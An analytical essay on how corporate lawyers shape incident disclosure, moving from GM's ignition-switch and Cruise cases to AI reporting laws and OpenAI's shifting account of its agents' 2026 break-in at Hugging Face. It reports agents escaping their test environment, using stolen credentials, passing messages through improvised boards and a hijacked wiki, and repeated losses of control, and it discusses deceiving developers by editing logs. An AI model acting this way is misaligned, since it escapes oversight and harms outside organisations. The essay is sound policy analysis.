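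Confidential settlements also kept the facts from outsiders. Brooke Melton died in a Cobalt in Georgia in 2010. In 2013 an expert working for her parents' lawyer took apart switches from different years and found that GM had changed the part, which GM's own investigators had missed. GM settled with the Meltons confidentially that year. Each such settlement is easy to defend, because the family gets paid without a trial and their lawyer's duty is to them. But the next family's lawyer may have to pay for the same expert work, and people still driving the cars learn nothing.

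GM took another ten months to recall the Cobalt after the Meltons' expert explained the cause. The law gives carmakers five days to report a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). E-mails show that GM was working with its parts supplier in mid-December 2013, two months before it told owners about the switch (Insurance Journal, 2014).

ACC Docket disputes the most serious charge against the lawyers, that they failed to spot a trend. It gives a hypothetical series of yearly ignition claims (3, 5, 7, 8, 8, 10, 12) and argues that a lawyer who saw similar numbers for four other components would have no obvious reason to single out the ignition. It adds that claims also depend on which kinds of cases plaintiffs' lawyers favor at the time, so a rise in lawsuits need not mean a rise in accidents. It also criticizes the Valukas report for never showing how many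 claims would have been normal.

This is a good objection to hindsight, but it applies only partly to GM, whose lawyers didn't have to infer the danger from a count. Their outside counsel had told them that the company was exposed, and the Meltons' expert found the cause by working on a single case. The article seems stronger in its other criticism, that the Valukas report may have been too lenient on senior lawyers, who ran a department where juniors did not feel able to escalate a concern.

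GM dismissed 15 employees, including a senior lawyer responsible for product liability cases, according to NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014). The Valukas report cleared Barra and Millikin and found no evidence of a deliberate cover-up.

### Sixty-eight words to avoid

In 2008 GM gave employees a presentation on how to write about possible safety problems. It listed 68 words to avoid, including "safety", "chaotic" and "problem", according to Design Engineering's *The 68 words GM engineers shouldn’t use*. The slides warned that "defect" "can be regarded as a legal admission" and advised against comparing a car to the Titanic or the Hindenburg. Time notes that the concern stated in the slides was that anything an employee wrote might become public.

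Some of the slides' advice is sensible. An engineer who calls a car a "rolling sarcophagus" in an e-mail doesn't tell a colleague what is wrong with it, and a plaintiff's lawyer would show the phrase to a jury. The slides told staff to stick to facts, as a good engineering manager would.

Unlike other words on the list, "safety" and "defect" are words a company needs to sort its own problems. GM's engineers had already wrongly decided that the stalls were not a safety issue. Staff who aren't allowed to write "safety" will find it harder to correct a mistake like that, and a colleague who searches the files for safety problems won't find their reports. The evidence does not show that the list caused the delay, because the engineers first misjudged the stalls in 2004, four years before the presentation.

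The Valukas report also describes GM employees who took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any, though the investigators did not trace this belief to an actual instruction. If there was no instruction, legal caution still affected GM's records. Engineers at an AI developer could become similarly cautious in what they write if they come to think that counsel prefers "unexpected behaviour" to "escape".

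### What late disclosure cost GM

In May 2014 GM agreed to pay NHTSA $35 million for reporting late. It also promised to improve how employees report possible defects and to meet the agency every two weeks about the recall, according to Foley & Lardner's *NHTSA and GM Agree to Resolve Timeliness Claims*.

In September 2015, federal prosecutors charged GM with wire fraud and with scheming to conceal information from its regulator. GM forfeited $900 million, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after three years if it cooperated. CBS News' *GM To Pay $900M To Settle Criminal Case Over Ignition Switches* reports that the company set aside another $575 million the same day to settle many of the civil suits. CBS reported at least 169 deaths linked to the ignition switch. GM had at first acknowledged 13, and its compensation fund eventually accepted 124 death claims.

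GM also had to accept an independent monitor. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*, the monitor's job covered both GM's reporting of safety issues and its public statements. This was unusual because it let an outsider check statements that GM's lawyers and press staff had approved.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. General Motors* describes GM as failing to disclose the defect from the spring of 2012 to February 2014. Confusion about what the switch did could excuse the lawyers for much of the decade before that, but it is a much weaker excuse for that period.

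### Cruise's first day

Eight years later, Cruise, the part of GM that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, failed to report a known fact to the same regulator, this time within hours. The most detailed account is a report that the law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote for the boards of Cruise and GM, which the companies published in January 2024.

At about 9:30 pm on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car began pulling over to the kerb, as it was designed to do after a minor collision. It dragged the woman, who was underneath, about 20 feet before stopping again. She survived with severe injuries, and the human driver fled.

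The first video Cruise's staff saw that night ended before the dragging. In its press statement, the company said that another car had launched the pedestrian in front of the robotaxi, which had "braked aggressively" to reduce the impact. The statement was accurate and corrected early news reports that blamed the robotaxi for the whole crash.

Before dawn on 3 October, Cruise staff obtained longer footage that showed the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees, including senior executives and members of the legal team, knew about the dragging before the company met regulators that day. Once staff had the footage, the press statement was a half-truth, but Cruise did not amend it, and its press staff kept giving it to reporters.

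During the day, Cruise's representatives held video calls with NHTSA, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and other officials. They planned to rely on the full footage to show what had happened, so nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. But Quinn Emanuel concluded that a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the footage clearly. The DMV later said that Cruise had shown it only the part up to the first stop, which Cruise disputed.

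Cruise's written report to NHTSA later on 3 October left out the dragging, as did a follow-up report about ten days later. A bad connection can't explain either omission, because someone had to choose the words in each report. Cruise had known the full facts since early in the morning on 3 October.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to officials. It did not find that employees had set out to deceive regulators. It said Cruise's leaders were fixated on correcting the story that their car had caused the crash. The lawyers shared that fixation, or at least did not end it. They plainly failed to do their job, which was to check whether a statement that was true on Monday night was still true on Tuesday morning.

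The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented information about its technology's safety. Cruise's chief executive resigned in November, and in December the company dismissed nine senior people, including its chief legal officer. Cruise's fines totaled about $2.1 million: $112,500 to California's Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA, and a $500,000 criminal fine it agreed to in November 2024, when it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. A month later GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. Cost and competition were major reasons for that decision, but losing the permits hurt Cruise far more than the fines did.

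### Did the lawyers hide things?

The recalls are harder to explain as lawyers simply hiding bad facts than Uber's attempt to pass off a data theft as paid research. If lawyers simply hid bad facts, the record should show them stopping people who wanted to tell the public, and the Uber case comes closest to that.

| Case | What kept the facts from regulators | What the record shows about lawyers |
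|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2016 | Managers disguised a theft and paid the thieves for silence | One in-house lawyer drafted the agreement, and others did not know |
| Peloton, 2018–21 | Not established | Nothing about their advice |
| GM, 2006–14 | Warnings from claims did not reach people who could order a recall | They settled the claims and received outside counsel's warnings |
| Cruise, 2023 | Staff kept to an early statement and a plan for the video | Some knew of the dragging before the calls with regulators |

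At GM, lawyers produced some of the clearest warnings. Outside counsel told the company that a jury might punish it, and a plaintiff's lawyer paid for the work that found the cause. Engineers made the first and probably the worst mistake when they decided that a car stalling on the road was not a safety problem. For most of the period, the in-house lawyers wrongly treated each crash as a claim to price.

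The lack of a plot does not excuse GM's settlement process. Lawyers designed it, and each payment partly bought confidentiality. A general counsel who hears only about expensive cases can truthfully say that nobody told him about the others, and because that answer is convenient, the company has little reason to change the system. The CPSC treats a company as knowing what its employees know, which removes most of the benefit of keeping the general counsel uninformed.

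People suing GM wanted the files of King & Spalding, one of its outside law firms, and argued that privilege does not protect communications made to further a crime. Federal judge Jesse Furman agreed in November 2015 that there was probable cause to think GM had committed a crime by failing to disclose the defect. But he refused to order the files produced, because the plaintiffs had not shown that the firm's papers were meant to further that crime, according to ABA Journal's *BigLaw firm doesn't have to turn over notes*. The ruling doesn't clear the lawyers, because the plaintiffs could not prove what the papers were meant to do without the documents they were asking for.

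At Cruise, unlike at GM, information reached the top within hours, and more than 100 people had it. But each group seems to have relied on a plan that somebody else had made. The press staff had an approved statement, and the people on the calls had a video that was supposed to show what had happened so that they didn't have to describe it. Preparing statements in advance keeps them consistent, which lawyers like because an opponent can exploit any difference between two accounts. But it also makes new facts harder to add, because several departments have already agreed on the text.

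AI developers could fail in either way. After a fifth complaint about the same dangerous chatbot answer, the legal department may know about a problem that the people training the model don't. A developer may also keep repeating an early statement about an escaped agent after the logs show that the statement was incomplete.

### Reports by the company's own law firm

Most of what is known about the lawyers at GM and Cruise comes from reports by law firms that the companies hired. Both reports contain material that embarrassed the client, and no journalist could have done the same work. For GM, Jenner & Block interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected over 41 million documents in less than three months. But each company chose its investigators and decided what they would investigate.

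Jenner & Block also had ties to GM. Insurance Journal (2014) describes it as the company's outside counsel. By 2015 Valukas, whose report had found no cover-up, was defending GM against a criminal charge of scheming to conceal. The U.S. Department of Justice's *General Motors Company- Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2015), a letter setting out the terms on which prosecutors would defer the case, is addressed to him and two of his partners as GM's lawyers.

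The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, had made a similar complaint within two weeks of the report's release. Its *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas re* (2014) called the report "a corporate defense against criminal charges" and said it omitted evidence that senior managers regarded stalling as a safety defect. The Meltons' lawyers said much the same after reading GM's documents in discovery, according to ABA Journal's *Documents show GM knew of ignition-switch issue*. Although they were representing clients, they had seen documents that most of the report's critics had not.

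For both GM and Cruise, the law firm's conclusion about intent was milder than the charge the company later settled. Valukas found no deliberate cover-up at GM, which then accepted responsibility for failing to disclose a deadly defect. Quinn Emanuel found no plan to mislead at Cruise, which then admitted submitting a false report to influence an investigation. This difference is a good reason to trust these reports more for dates, documents and meeting attendance than for what people intended. It doesn't prove that either firm was wrong, because companies do settle charges they might have beaten at trial, and prosecutors charged no individual at GM.

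Outsiders can't easily check the law firms' work, because the raw interviews usually stay secret. Courthouse News reported that GM gave plaintiffs the Valukas report and the documents it cites, but withheld the interviewers' notes and memos. The plaintiffs argued that GM could not publish the report's conclusions while withholding the material behind them, but Judge Furman ruled for GM in January 2015.

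The judge's reasons follow the ordinary law of privilege fairly closely. Jenner & Block had told employees that the interviews were confidential and would help GM get legal advice. S.D.N.Y.'s *In re* (2015) records that GM had hired the firm in light of a criminal investigation and the civil suits it expected. Thompson Hine's *Privilege Covers Lawyer Notes from GM Ignition Switch Investigation, District Court Finds* explains that both attorney-client privilege and work-product protection covered the notes, summaries and formal memos from more than 350 interviews. GM did not waive either protection by publishing the report, because it was not using the interviews as evidence in its own defence.

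Under the ruling, a developer that wants to be open could publish its lawyers' findings on an AI incident and still protect what employees told the lawyers in confidence, at least in a court that follows Furman. If publishing had ended GM's protection for the interview notes, its counsel would have had a strong argument for publishing nothing. But because the notes stay private, a reader can't tell whether an engineer said something sharper than the report does, or whether the investigators pressed a lawyer about the warnings on punitive damages. To find out, the plaintiffs had to question the witnesses again, this time under oath.

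## What does the law now require AI developers to report?

American companies that sell household goods have to report a possible danger before anyone has proved it. Until recently, AI developers had no comparable duty in most of the world. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counted only two jurisdictions, China and the European Union, that required incident reports for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. California and New York have since passed laws too. Yet Fischer and Presta wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* at the end of November 2026 that companies still decide how, when and what to report after an AI system escapes containment. The way the new laws define an incident leaves companies much of that freedom.

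### Who has to report, and when

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires all "frontier developers" to report critical safety incidents. The term covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The act's fines apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year, so a smaller one that doesn't report faces no civil penalty under it.

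New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to change it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that revenue now determines who counts as a large developer. The final act also omits outside audits and whistleblower protections and sets lower fines than the original proposal, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

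The EU's AI Act requires reports from providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models, which could cause large-scale harm. A voluntary Code of Practice adds specific deadlines. OpenAI has signed the entire code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
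|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| What they report | "Critical safety incidents", most of which involve injury or catastrophe | "Critical safety incidents", under a law amended to resemble California's | "Serious incidents": death, or serious harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment |
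| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that an incident occurred | The Act names no starting point |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; the Code's deadlines include 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services, with no access through public-records requests | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
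| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | Civil fines | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

New York's 72-hour deadline can fall later than California's 15-day deadline because the two periods start at different points. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, singles out the shorter deadline as a marked departure. California's period starts when the developer discovers the incident. New York's starts once the developer has "made or reached the determination" that a critical safety incident occurred, according to the governor's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). If engineers discover an escape on 1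 March 2027 and the company's lawyers conclude on 20 March that it meets the definition, California's report is due on 16 March and New York's on 23 March.

Under an earlier version of the New York bill, the 72-hour reporting period would have started when the developer learned facts that supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Counsel would have found it much harder to delay that start than the one in the final version, which depends on when the developer reaches a legal conclusion. The SEC's four-day rule for cybersecurity incidents has the same weakness.

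A report under either state law can be very short. On California's form, a developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. IRMI lists the same four items for New York. Neither list includes the cause, the victim or the fix. A California developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but does not have to.

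### A break-in with no injuries

Suppose a California developer is testing how well its experimental agents can hack. The agents escape their test environment, use a stolen password to enter another company's servers and copy some files. Nobody is hurt, and the other company spends $5 million on the clean-up. This hypothetical case resembles the attack on Hugging Face closely enough to test the definition.

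SB 53 can apply even though the developer never released the model, because the act defines a frontier model by the computing used to train it. Lawmakers plainly had internal use in mind when they wrote the reporting form. Counsel could check whether the experimental model passed 10²⁶ operations, but the count includes both the original training run and later modifications.

To be reportable, the break-in must then fit one of four descriptions.

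One reportable incident is unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or bodily injury. The agents took someone else's files, and nobody was hurt. Even if an agent had copied its own weights to the other company's server, this clause would not apply unless someone was injured or killed.

Another reportable incident is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The act defines that risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of several listed things. These agents did two of them when they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. The state could argue that any resulting harm counts, because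 the $1 billion threshold applies to the risk and not to the harm that followed. The developer would answer that a catastrophic risk materialises only when a catastrophe happens. That is the more natural reading, and the damage here is half a percent of the threshold. The state couldn't count a fall in the victim's share price, because the act excludes lost equity value.

The act also covers loss of control of a model, but only if it causes death or bodily injury. It doesn't define "loss of control", so the state could argue that the developer lost control when the agents left the test environment, while the developer could argue that it was able to shut them down at any time. Unless someone was hurt, that dispute doesn't matter, and the clause would not have required a report on any of the 80-odd losses of control that California alleges OpenAI admitted. Lawmakers chose this limit deliberately.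 A California State Assembly analysis lists, among the amendments to the bill, narrowing some kinds of incident to those that result in harm.

The remaining clause covers a model that deceives its developer, and it requires no injury. Most of the legal argument would therefore be about its wording:

- *"Deceptive techniques".* An agent that exploits a software flaw has broken a lock without necessarily deceiving anyone. If it disguised its traffic or edited its logs, the state would have a much better case.
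- *"Against the frontier developer".* Logging in with a stolen password deceives the other company. The state would need to find a trick aimed at the developer itself.
- *"To subvert the controls or monitoring".* The developer could say that the agents wanted the files and got past its controls only incidentally. The state could answer that getting past them was a necessary step, so the agents did it on purpose.
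- *"Outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".* The developer would say that it was running a hacking test and got hacking. But "this behavior" most naturally refers to deceiving the developer, which a hacking test isn't designed to elicit. The state could add that the agents left the context of the evaluation when they left the test environment.
- *"Materially increased catastrophic risk".* The developer would point out that it never released the model and has fixed the flaw. The state would say that an agent able to escape and attack strangers is what lawmakers were worried about. The act doesn't say what the risk must have increased from.

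The state has to win all five points. If it had an independent 70% chance on each, it would win overall about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). In practice the chances would not be independent, because evidence that an agent edited its logs would help the state on several points at once. Even so, a competent lawyer could advise in good faith that this developer has nothing to report.

An earlier version of New York's bill had a definition that fits the example better. According to Mondaq, it treated a model acting without a user's request as a possible sign of serious danger that the developer had to report. The agents' break-in would very probably have qualified. Pozza and colleagues say that the final act aligns some key definitions with California's.

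### Why a cautious lawyer might not file anyway

A developer that files a report just to be safe when the law is unclear may help a plaintiff's lawyer. A company that reports a dangerous household product can deny in the same report that the product is defective. SB 53 offers no such protection, and its form requires "the reasons the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident". To file under the deception clause, the developer would have to write that its model deceived it in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk.

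SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but it doesn't make them privileged or inadmissible in court. It lets the attorney general share them with other agencies, so lawmakers evidently expected the attorney general to have them. The attorney general, who has already sued OpenAI on other grounds, is the only official who can sue under the act.

Counsel also has to consider what "discovering" an incident means. The developer might discover the break-in on Monday but not look for signs of deception in the logs until a month later, and a lawyer could argue that the 15 days start only then. The CPSC closes a similar loophole for household products by assuming that a company knows what a diligent investigation would have found, but SB 53 has no such rule.

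SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is too small to change many decisions. In the earlier invented example, with $40 million in liability and $10 million in concealment costs, silence was cheaper unless the facts had more than an 80% chance of emerging. Adding the SB 53 fine lowers that threshold to about 78%. For a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum EU fine would be $600 million, which would lower the threshold to about 6%. This assumes that the law clearly applies and that the regulator imposes the full fine.

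SB 53 may have more effect on what large developers publish. They can be fined for a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. They can also be fined for breaking their own published safety framework, which must describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Counsel therefore has a reason to keep the framework's promises modest.

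### The European definition and the research exemption

The example fits the European definition more easily. The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of the listed harms (DLA Piper, 2025). The developer's lawyers could argue that copying files doesn't seriously harm property, especially if the victim still has them. A regulator could point to the $5 million clean-up and, if the files held personal data, argue that the break-in infringed rules that protect fundamental rights. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. A signatory to the Code should find it harder to dispute that the five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches applies.

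The stronger defence in Europe is that the Act does not apply to unreleased models. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that Article 2(8) excludes testing before a model goes on the market, and that the reporting duty in Article 55(1)(c) applies to models already on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) adds that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. If this is right, the reporting duty is missing when it is most needed, because developers test dangerous abilities before release. Küsters contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators also examine accidents on test flights.

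Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models a company never releases publicly may still fall under the EU AI Act. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance points out in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* that one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. On the Alliance's argument, a developer whose agents all ran on unreleased models would have a better defence than OpenAI does. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

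OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. But as of 18 September it had filed no formal report on another incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In that case, outside researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. Euractiv suggests that the company may read "serious incident" fairly narrowly. Lawyers very probably advised on both decisions, since classifying incidents under a legal definition is ordinary work for counsel, but no public record shows what they said.

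To make developers less cautious about reporting, the Commission maintains that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* casts doubt on whether this will hold in practice. Although the Commission can decide how it treats a report, it can't stop an American plaintiff from asking for a copy.

### The Commission's enquiries

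The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). In October it sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had broken into outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any EU organisations.

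The European Commission may open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said it was still assessing both companies' answers. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. On that theory, the Commission might be able to act without settling whether the companies had to report the incidents, but it would still have to overcome the research exemption.

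These requests give counsel less discretion than the reporting duty does. A developer can decide that an event was not a serious incident, and nobody may ever check. But once the Commission has asked about a particular event, it can fine the developer for supplying incomplete information. The developer's lawyers therefore have to weigh the risk of giving the Commission evidence against the risk of a fine for leaving it out.

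### What confidential reports leave the public

California's lawmakers kept incident reports secret because they found that publishing them could endanger people or make an incident harder to deal with. That is a good reason to withhold the details of an unfixed flaw. Secrecy may also make reports more candid, since developers can describe a failure without publicizing it.

But secrecy makes these reports much less useful to everyone else. SB 53 does not require the developer to tell the public or the company its agents broke into. That company can file its own report, because the state must accept reports from anyone. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. An incident in February 2027 might therefore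 first appear in January 2028, as part of a total. Since few companies train models this large, officials may have to keep the report very general to avoid identifying one of them.

Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These could cover a model's escape that isn't a critical safety incident, because a developer's framework has to address models that get around oversight. But the summaries are confidential too, as are employee reports under the act's whistleblower rules. Those rules protect certain safety staff who go to the attorney general, a federal authority or the right people inside the company, but do not mention staff who go to journalists.

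In Europe, it can be hard for outsiders to find out even whether a report exists. After OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to each other, The Next Web wrote that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed receiving an incident report but would not say when it arrived. Euractiv wrote in the same month that OpenAI had not reported the incident. One outlet may be mistaken, or the two may mean different things by a report. Either way, the public cannot check whether OpenAI met the Act's standard of "without undue delay".

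### What Anthropic now owes its investors

Anthropic has had further duties since its shares began trading publicly in November 2026. In its prospectus, the company admitted that people or models had got around its safeguards and might do so again. That statement will still be accurate after each new failure, but it won't tell investors how serious any of them was.

Lawyers check a prospectus with particular care because investors who bought shares in the offering can sue over a material misstatement or omission without proving that the company meant to mislead them. A developer that sells shares privately must also not defraud its investors, but it can tell them about an incident in confidence and does not have to publish a prospectus.

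As a listed company, Anthropic also has to file annual and quarterly reports and disclose certain events between them. The SEC's list of those events has no item specifically about AI incidents, and the cybersecurity item, Item 1.05, may not cover an agent that attacks only outsiders. Anthropic could therefore sometimes lawfully wait until its next quarterly report to disclose a break-in, or never disclose it if it is too minor to matter to investors. But while an important break-in remains undisclosed, executives who know about it can't legally trade the company's shares, and the company can't selectively tell an analyst or large shareholder. A private developer's lawyers have much less reason to worry about insider trading or selective disclosure.

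Listed companies in the US must also describe material legal proceedings, including any they know a government authority is contemplating, so regulators' enquiries may become public. If the Commission decides to investigate both companies, Anthropic's lawyers will have to consider whether to include a possible fine of 3% of turnover in its next report to shareholders. OpenAI's lawyers would not have to consider this until the company files to sell shares to the public.

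## How did OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack change between July and November 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI does not sell shares to the public, so it didn't have to disclose the attack to investors in an SEC filing. Between 21 July and 1 October, it still issued a statement and two updates, gave a conference talk, and published a 38-page report and a count of the organisations it had warned. Each later account added facts. Investigators had only just found some of them, but people inside OpenAI had known others since before the attack.

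Lawyers took part in OpenAI's response, but no public record shows which sentences they wrote or cut. Timing is the best clue to whether new facts or legal caution explain a change. If OpenAI learned a fact only after publishing a statement, the fact's absence from that statement is not evidence of legal caution.

### What OpenAI knew, and whom it had told

Most of what outsiders know about the early warnings comes from two documents OpenAI published on 26 August 2026, a technical incident report and a shorter post titled *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*.

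| Date (2026) | What people at OpenAI knew | What OpenAI told outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team had seen an agent use an improvised message board and agents reach the internet without permission | Nothing on record |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to agents in a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop | Nothing on record |
| 5–6 July | A second alert revealed an administrator-level compromise of an internal software service | It reported a flaw to the software's maker |
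| 16–17 July | Hugging Face had announced an attack by an unidentified AI agent | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A third alert led to Hugging Face credentials that agents had taken | It told Hugging Face that its models were probably involved |
| 21 July | Its models had carried out the attack | First public statement |
| 28–29 July | Agents had also used accounts on other services | Two updates to the statement |
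| August | Agents had used message boards since May and had attacked OpenAI's own systems | A talk at the Black Hat security conference |
| 26 August | Staff had not acted on some early signals | Technical report and blog post |
| 5 September | Some employees had known for weeks that agents had taken over a German wiki | It acknowledged that it had not disclosed this |
| 1 October | A review of about 50 petabytes of data was under way | It had notified more than 100 organisations |
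| By 16 November | It had lost control of agents more than 80 times, California alleges | It gave the state this figure, California alleges |

OpenAI describes the 27 June alert in the body of the technical report but omits it from the report's closing table of key events and from the post's timeline, both of which include the 19 July alert. The staff who answered the June alert worked out that agents in a hacking test were using an internal service as a message board and as a route into the network. Eight days later, according to OpenAI, the leaders handling the next alert did not know about the message board. These accounts are consistent if the first team's finding never reached those leaders, much as warnings at General Motors never reached anyone who could order a recall.

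The June alert would probably help a plaintiff more than anything else in the report, because it shows that people looked at the problem and decided to let it continue. That would give counsel a reason to keep it out of the summaries. But a lawyer who wanted to hide it would have cut it from the body too, and an editor may have thought that an alert nobody acted on was not a key event.

### The first statement

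OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, told Hugging Face that day and disclosed the link publicly the next. This was very fast compared with the earlier cases, such as Uber's, where the company took 372 days to disclose its breach.

Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so it would probably have identified the company soon even if OpenAI had said nothing. A lawyer who cared only about limiting liability might therefore also have advised disclosure, but would have wanted a shorter statement. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) volunteered that it had run the test without some of its usual safeguards, that the agents had used stolen credentials, and that one of the models was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which it was already selling. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported the admission about safeguards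 the same day. Within two weeks, the Iowa Attorney General's Office and 14 others were quoting that admission back to OpenAI, along with one commentator's paraphrase of it as "no guardrails".

Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, thought lawyers had too little to do with the statement. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes him as writing that if he had committed a serious computer crime, "my press release would have been written by lawyers, not my marketing team". OpenAI's statement gives his view some support, since it includes a friendly quotation from Hugging Face's chief executive and invites security teams to apply for access to OpenAI's models.

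OpenAI originally wrote that its "security team discovered this anomalous activity internally." The sentence comes directly after a description of agents running code on Hugging Face's servers, so most readers would take it to mean that OpenAI caught the attack itself. But according to the August timeline, Hugging Face detected and stopped the agents, which were inside its production systems from 11 to 13 July, and announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised its alert on 19 July because agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI later wrote that this activity played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. While investigating the activity, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face then confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack.

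The sentence is defensible, because an internal alert did start the inquiry that led to the link. In the next paragraph, OpenAI also credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own systems before the two companies spoke. But new facts can't explain the wording, since the people who made the link on 20 July knew how they had made it. Counsel might have liked the sentence because a developer that notices its own accident looks more careful than one that doesn't. Press staff would have liked it for much the same reason, and they had one day to write the statement.

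The California Attorney General's Office later gave a simpler account of the sequence, alleging that OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In OpenAI's published timeline, OpenAI's own alert came before Hugging Face's confirmation.

The more serious omission was an earlier compromise and OpenAI's response to it. OpenAI wrote on 21 July that its tests run in a "highly isolated environment" and that the agents had escaped through a previously unknown flaw. It did not mention that agents had taken administrator control of the same internal service in late June, that its security staff had responded on 5 July, or that hacking tests had resumed on 7 July, one day before agents reached the internet again. The security staff knew about the compromise by 6 July, when OpenAI reported the flaw behind it to the software's maker.

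This omission could support a deception claim better than the sentence about detection could. OpenAI had raised the subject of how its agents got out, and a reader would want to know that agents had recently broken through the same service. Counsel who knew about the July compromise had a strong reason to leave it out, because earlier warnings help prove negligence. Engineers also had a reason, since they had made the link only one day earlier and may not have known how the two events were related. OpenAI did call its findings preliminary. Both explanations fit, and nobody has published the drafts that could show which is right.

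### A week of questions

Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives wanted more details, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions the day before, saying the company was still investigating. OpenAI promised to publish a technical report after its review. On 25 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency". He said he had asked OpenAI both to release the details of the hack for others to study and to provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

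The statement "We are still investigating" was true, and a lawyer would also tell an executive to say it. Legal caution is less likely to explain the promise of a report, because a company looks much worse if it publicly promises a full account and then says nothing.

OpenAI updated its statement on 28 July. A week earlier it had called the most capable model involved a "pre-release model". Now it said the model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release, and that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. This was probably a genuine correction, since "pre-release" suggests that a release is coming. The change also reassured customers, and it suits the argument that the EU's AI Act does not cover models used only for research.

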